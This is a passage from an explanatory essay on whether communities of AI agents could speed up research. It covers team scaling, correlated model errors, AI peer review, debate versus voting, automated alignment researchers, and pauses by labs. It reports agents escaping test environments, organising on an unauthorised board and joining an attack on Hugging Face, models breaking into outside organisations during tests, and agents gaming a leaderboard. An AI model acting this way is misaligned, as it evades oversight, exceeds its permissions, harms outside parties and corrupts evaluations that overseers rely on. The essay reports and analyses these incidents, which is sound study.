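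Hall means this as a reason not to imagine machines with incomprehensible minds, but it also supports much of the argument for an intelligence explosion. A community that ran 100 times as fast as the human one would do a century of research in a year, provided its experiments sped up as much.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect intelligence to grow "like a city", out of billions of people interacting with even more AI agents. They reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself. They argue that earlier growth in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy they helped to run.

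Evans and his co-authors also draw on their research on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps often read like an argument between several people who question and correct one another. Strengthening this pattern made the models more accurate, and training that rewarded only correct answers made the pattern more common. They think agents could do the same on a large scale by copying themselves, giving the copies separate tasks and combining the results. They want developers to put as much effort into "agent institutions", with fixed roles like those of judge and attorney in a courtroom, as into the agents themselves.

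The findings about reasoning models complicate part of this argument, because if one model can contain a productive debate, a single system could have the benefits of a society, and an explosion could still happen inside it. Yudkowsky thinks it matters little whether an observer counts a hundred agents or one, as long as they pursue a goal coherently. The history is also better evidence that organisation raises capability than that it does so quickly, because language and writing took many generations to have an effect. Evans and colleagues write that the intelligence explosion "is already here", but they mean something much slower and broader than Good did.

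Petter Holme, who studies networks, admires Evans's work but calls this argument hollow in his blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He writes that groups can be stupid as well as intelligent, and that the falling returns to academic research suggest collective intelligence doesn't scale well. The two effects might now be in balance, in which case neither people nor agents would get much further, but Holme says nobody knows whether they are. He wants people to stop arguing from analogies with human society, and he distrusts promises from people with a stake in them. Three members of a research team at Google wrote the *Science* essay.

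### Does a larger group do better?

For a group to work as a research community, its members have to judge claims independently, disagree when they have reason to, and remember what others have tried. They also need a way to credit good work and abandon bad ideas. Experiments on groups of language models give some evidence about each of these requirements.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team and task, giving each the same amount of computing. The largest gain over a single agent was 81 per cent, on financial analysis that the team could split into parts. The largest loss was 70 per cent, on planning tasks in which each step depended on the last. When one agent could already solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, adding more agents tended to make the results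 worse.

Agents that worked separately and then combined their answers amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a central agent checked the work first. Machine teams therefore seem to need something like a referee. But because the budget was fixed, this tested how the agents were organised. A company that could afford more chips might still gain by adding agents that wouldn't be worthwhile on a fixed budget.

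Coordination also takes more work as a group grows. If every agent reads a message from every other agent each round, ten agents read 90 messages and 100 agents read 9,900. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams made of copies of one model improved as they grew, reached a peak and then got worse.

AI agents can coordinate in large numbers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July 2026 and set up an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to organise.

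The incident prompted Gusev and Bernal Neira to try similar groups on legitimate research. They gave teams of commercially available agents a topic and access to papers and tools, and told them to keep making progress, but gave them no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed every result. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months.

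### Copies that make the same mistakes

A large group judges well only if its members' errors are reasonably independent. Suppose five models each answer 60 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time, rising to about 98 per cent with 101 models. But if every model makes the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time, however many vote.

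Real models are somewhere in between. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models' answers to questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be due to the questions, because people also fall for tempting wrong answers, but shared mistakes make a vote less reliable whatever their cause.

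In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which models were right.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra judges. If n judges score something, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (rho), their average is as reliable as that of this many independent judges:

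n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between judges is 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 2.5. At a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 10. A developer who wants better judgement therefore gains more by making the judges more different than by adding copies.

Shared errors are a particular problem when one model grades another. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is mistaken. If a developer used its current model to grade a successor, the grades would be least accurate on the questions where the successor had improved. Some research systems already depend on their own reviewers.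 The AI Scientist, for example, uses an automated reviewer to decide which results to keep from the papers it generates, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

Groups of models do better at finding faults. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. Pooling their findings works better than voting because only one reviewer has to find an error, and the others can then check it. The seven errors they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. He didn't count false alarms, and a combined list of criticisms could contain many.

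Human reviewers still add to what AI reviewers find. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a reviewing agent scored higher on average than the best human reviewer of each paper, but the AI reviewers repeated one another's points far more than the human reviewers did. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI reviews of 72 student projects with reviews by other students. The AI caught technical errors that people missed, but it was worse at interpreting the statistics and at criticism that required knowledge of the field.

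### Does debate help?

Longino thought that communities become objective through criticism, so models might correct one another by arguing. Choi, Zhu and Li tested this in *Debate or Vote* (2025) with groups of five copies of a small model. They compared a vote on the copies' first answers with a debate, in which each copy saw the others' answers and could revise its own before a final vote. The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of questions.

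| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting produced most of the benefit, and longer debates made the results worse. Choi and his co-authors explain this with a mathematical model in which each copy shifts its belief towards the answers it sees. The copies therefore tend to follow the majority, whether it is right or wrong. On average, the shifts towards and away from the truth cancel out, so debate leaves each copy's expected accuracy unchanged.

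The result depends on the copies giving right and wrong answers equal weight. Debate can help if right answers have more influence, for example because each copy reports its confidence and the confident ones are more often right, as *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory in which debate beats voting under other conditions. The models in the table are small and old, and larger ones may argue better. In research, a proof checker or an experiment can give the right answer more influence, because it favours that answer regardless of how many agents believe it. Disagreement among machines should therefore be most useful where such a test exists.

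### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley reported on a small machine research community that had such a test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), they asked agents to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth).

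For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several benchmarks. The agents posted their results and code to a shared forum, and a leaderboard ranked the methods. Each agent started every round afresh, with a file recording what it had already tried.

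For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the human proposals closed 20 per cent on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher.

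Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that this is not a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. The agents' methods also beat the untrained models on unseen benchmarks, so the improvement was probably not just luck, but this doesn't show how large the agents' lead over the human researchers was.

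Sharing results seems to have helped. In a test on sycophancy, agents using the forum closed 23.3 per cent of the gap, compared with 17.1 per cent without it, though each figure comes from a single run. The agents also abandoned methods that were doing badly, and on two of the behaviours they switched to a different type of training once it scored better.

The agents' methods varied little, however. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of them used the same basic technique, taken from the literature. Groups that explored more widely did not score higher, so the lack of variety did no obvious harm. Starting the agents from human ideas did not help either. Variety may matter more when there is no benchmark that can quickly show which of two methods is better.

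The agents earned credit through a leaderboard, and some of them tried to exploit it. A monitoring program and a follow-up review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score, as human researchers do when they repeat an experiment until it works. The experimenters guarded against another common abuse, inventing a new rationale after seeing the results, by locking each agent's paper beforehand.

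One part of the study comes close to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding ways to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But Sonnet improved Opus's behaviour, not its capabilities, so the study doesn't show that a weaker model can build a stronger one.

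Chen, Wen and Kirchner limit their conclusions to failures that people already know how to measure, and note that the best researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than their volunteers. They expect harder problems to slow the agents down, because some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days. Testing each idea would then take several days, so an agent couldn't try 150 of them in a weekend.

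### Chips, electricity, money and permission

A machine community that reviewed all its own work would still run on equipment that people own, and a large effort can be expensive. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about 10,000 agents working on the Navier-Stokes problem for OpenAI produced some 130 billion tokens. An outside estimate puts the price to an ordinary customer at several million dollars, and includes a guess that the computing cost OpenAI itself about $1 million. A large company can afford that for one problem, but not for every idea its agents might have.

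Electricity is another constraint. A million chips that each use 700 watts, as the H100 does, need 700 megawatts before cooling, about the output of a large power station. Someone has to build the station, connect it to the data centre and get permission for both. A successful machine community might earn enough to pay for more chips and power, but its owners would decide whether to buy them, and governments could refuse permission.

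In 2026, people could still slow the process down. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says it also delayed its largest planned training run of that type until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, announced on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models. Press reports disagree about which incident prompted this pause, but the Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards.

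It is harder to tell how these pauses affected the pace of research. METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace over a period that included its pause. OpenAI completed the machine-checked version of its Yang-Mills proof on 16 October, so at least some of its models were probably working on hard problems by then. Both companies chose when to pause and how much to stop, and each had a reason to keep going if its competitors did. Anthropic says it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", which would reduce this competitive pressure. In Chalmers's terms, a pause is a defeater rather than a lack of ability.

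People can withhold permission only if they know what the machines are doing. An Anthropic study, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that teams of agents produced more effective solutions than single agents but were less faithful to what people wanted. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal how badly its models would behave in the incidents. On 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out.
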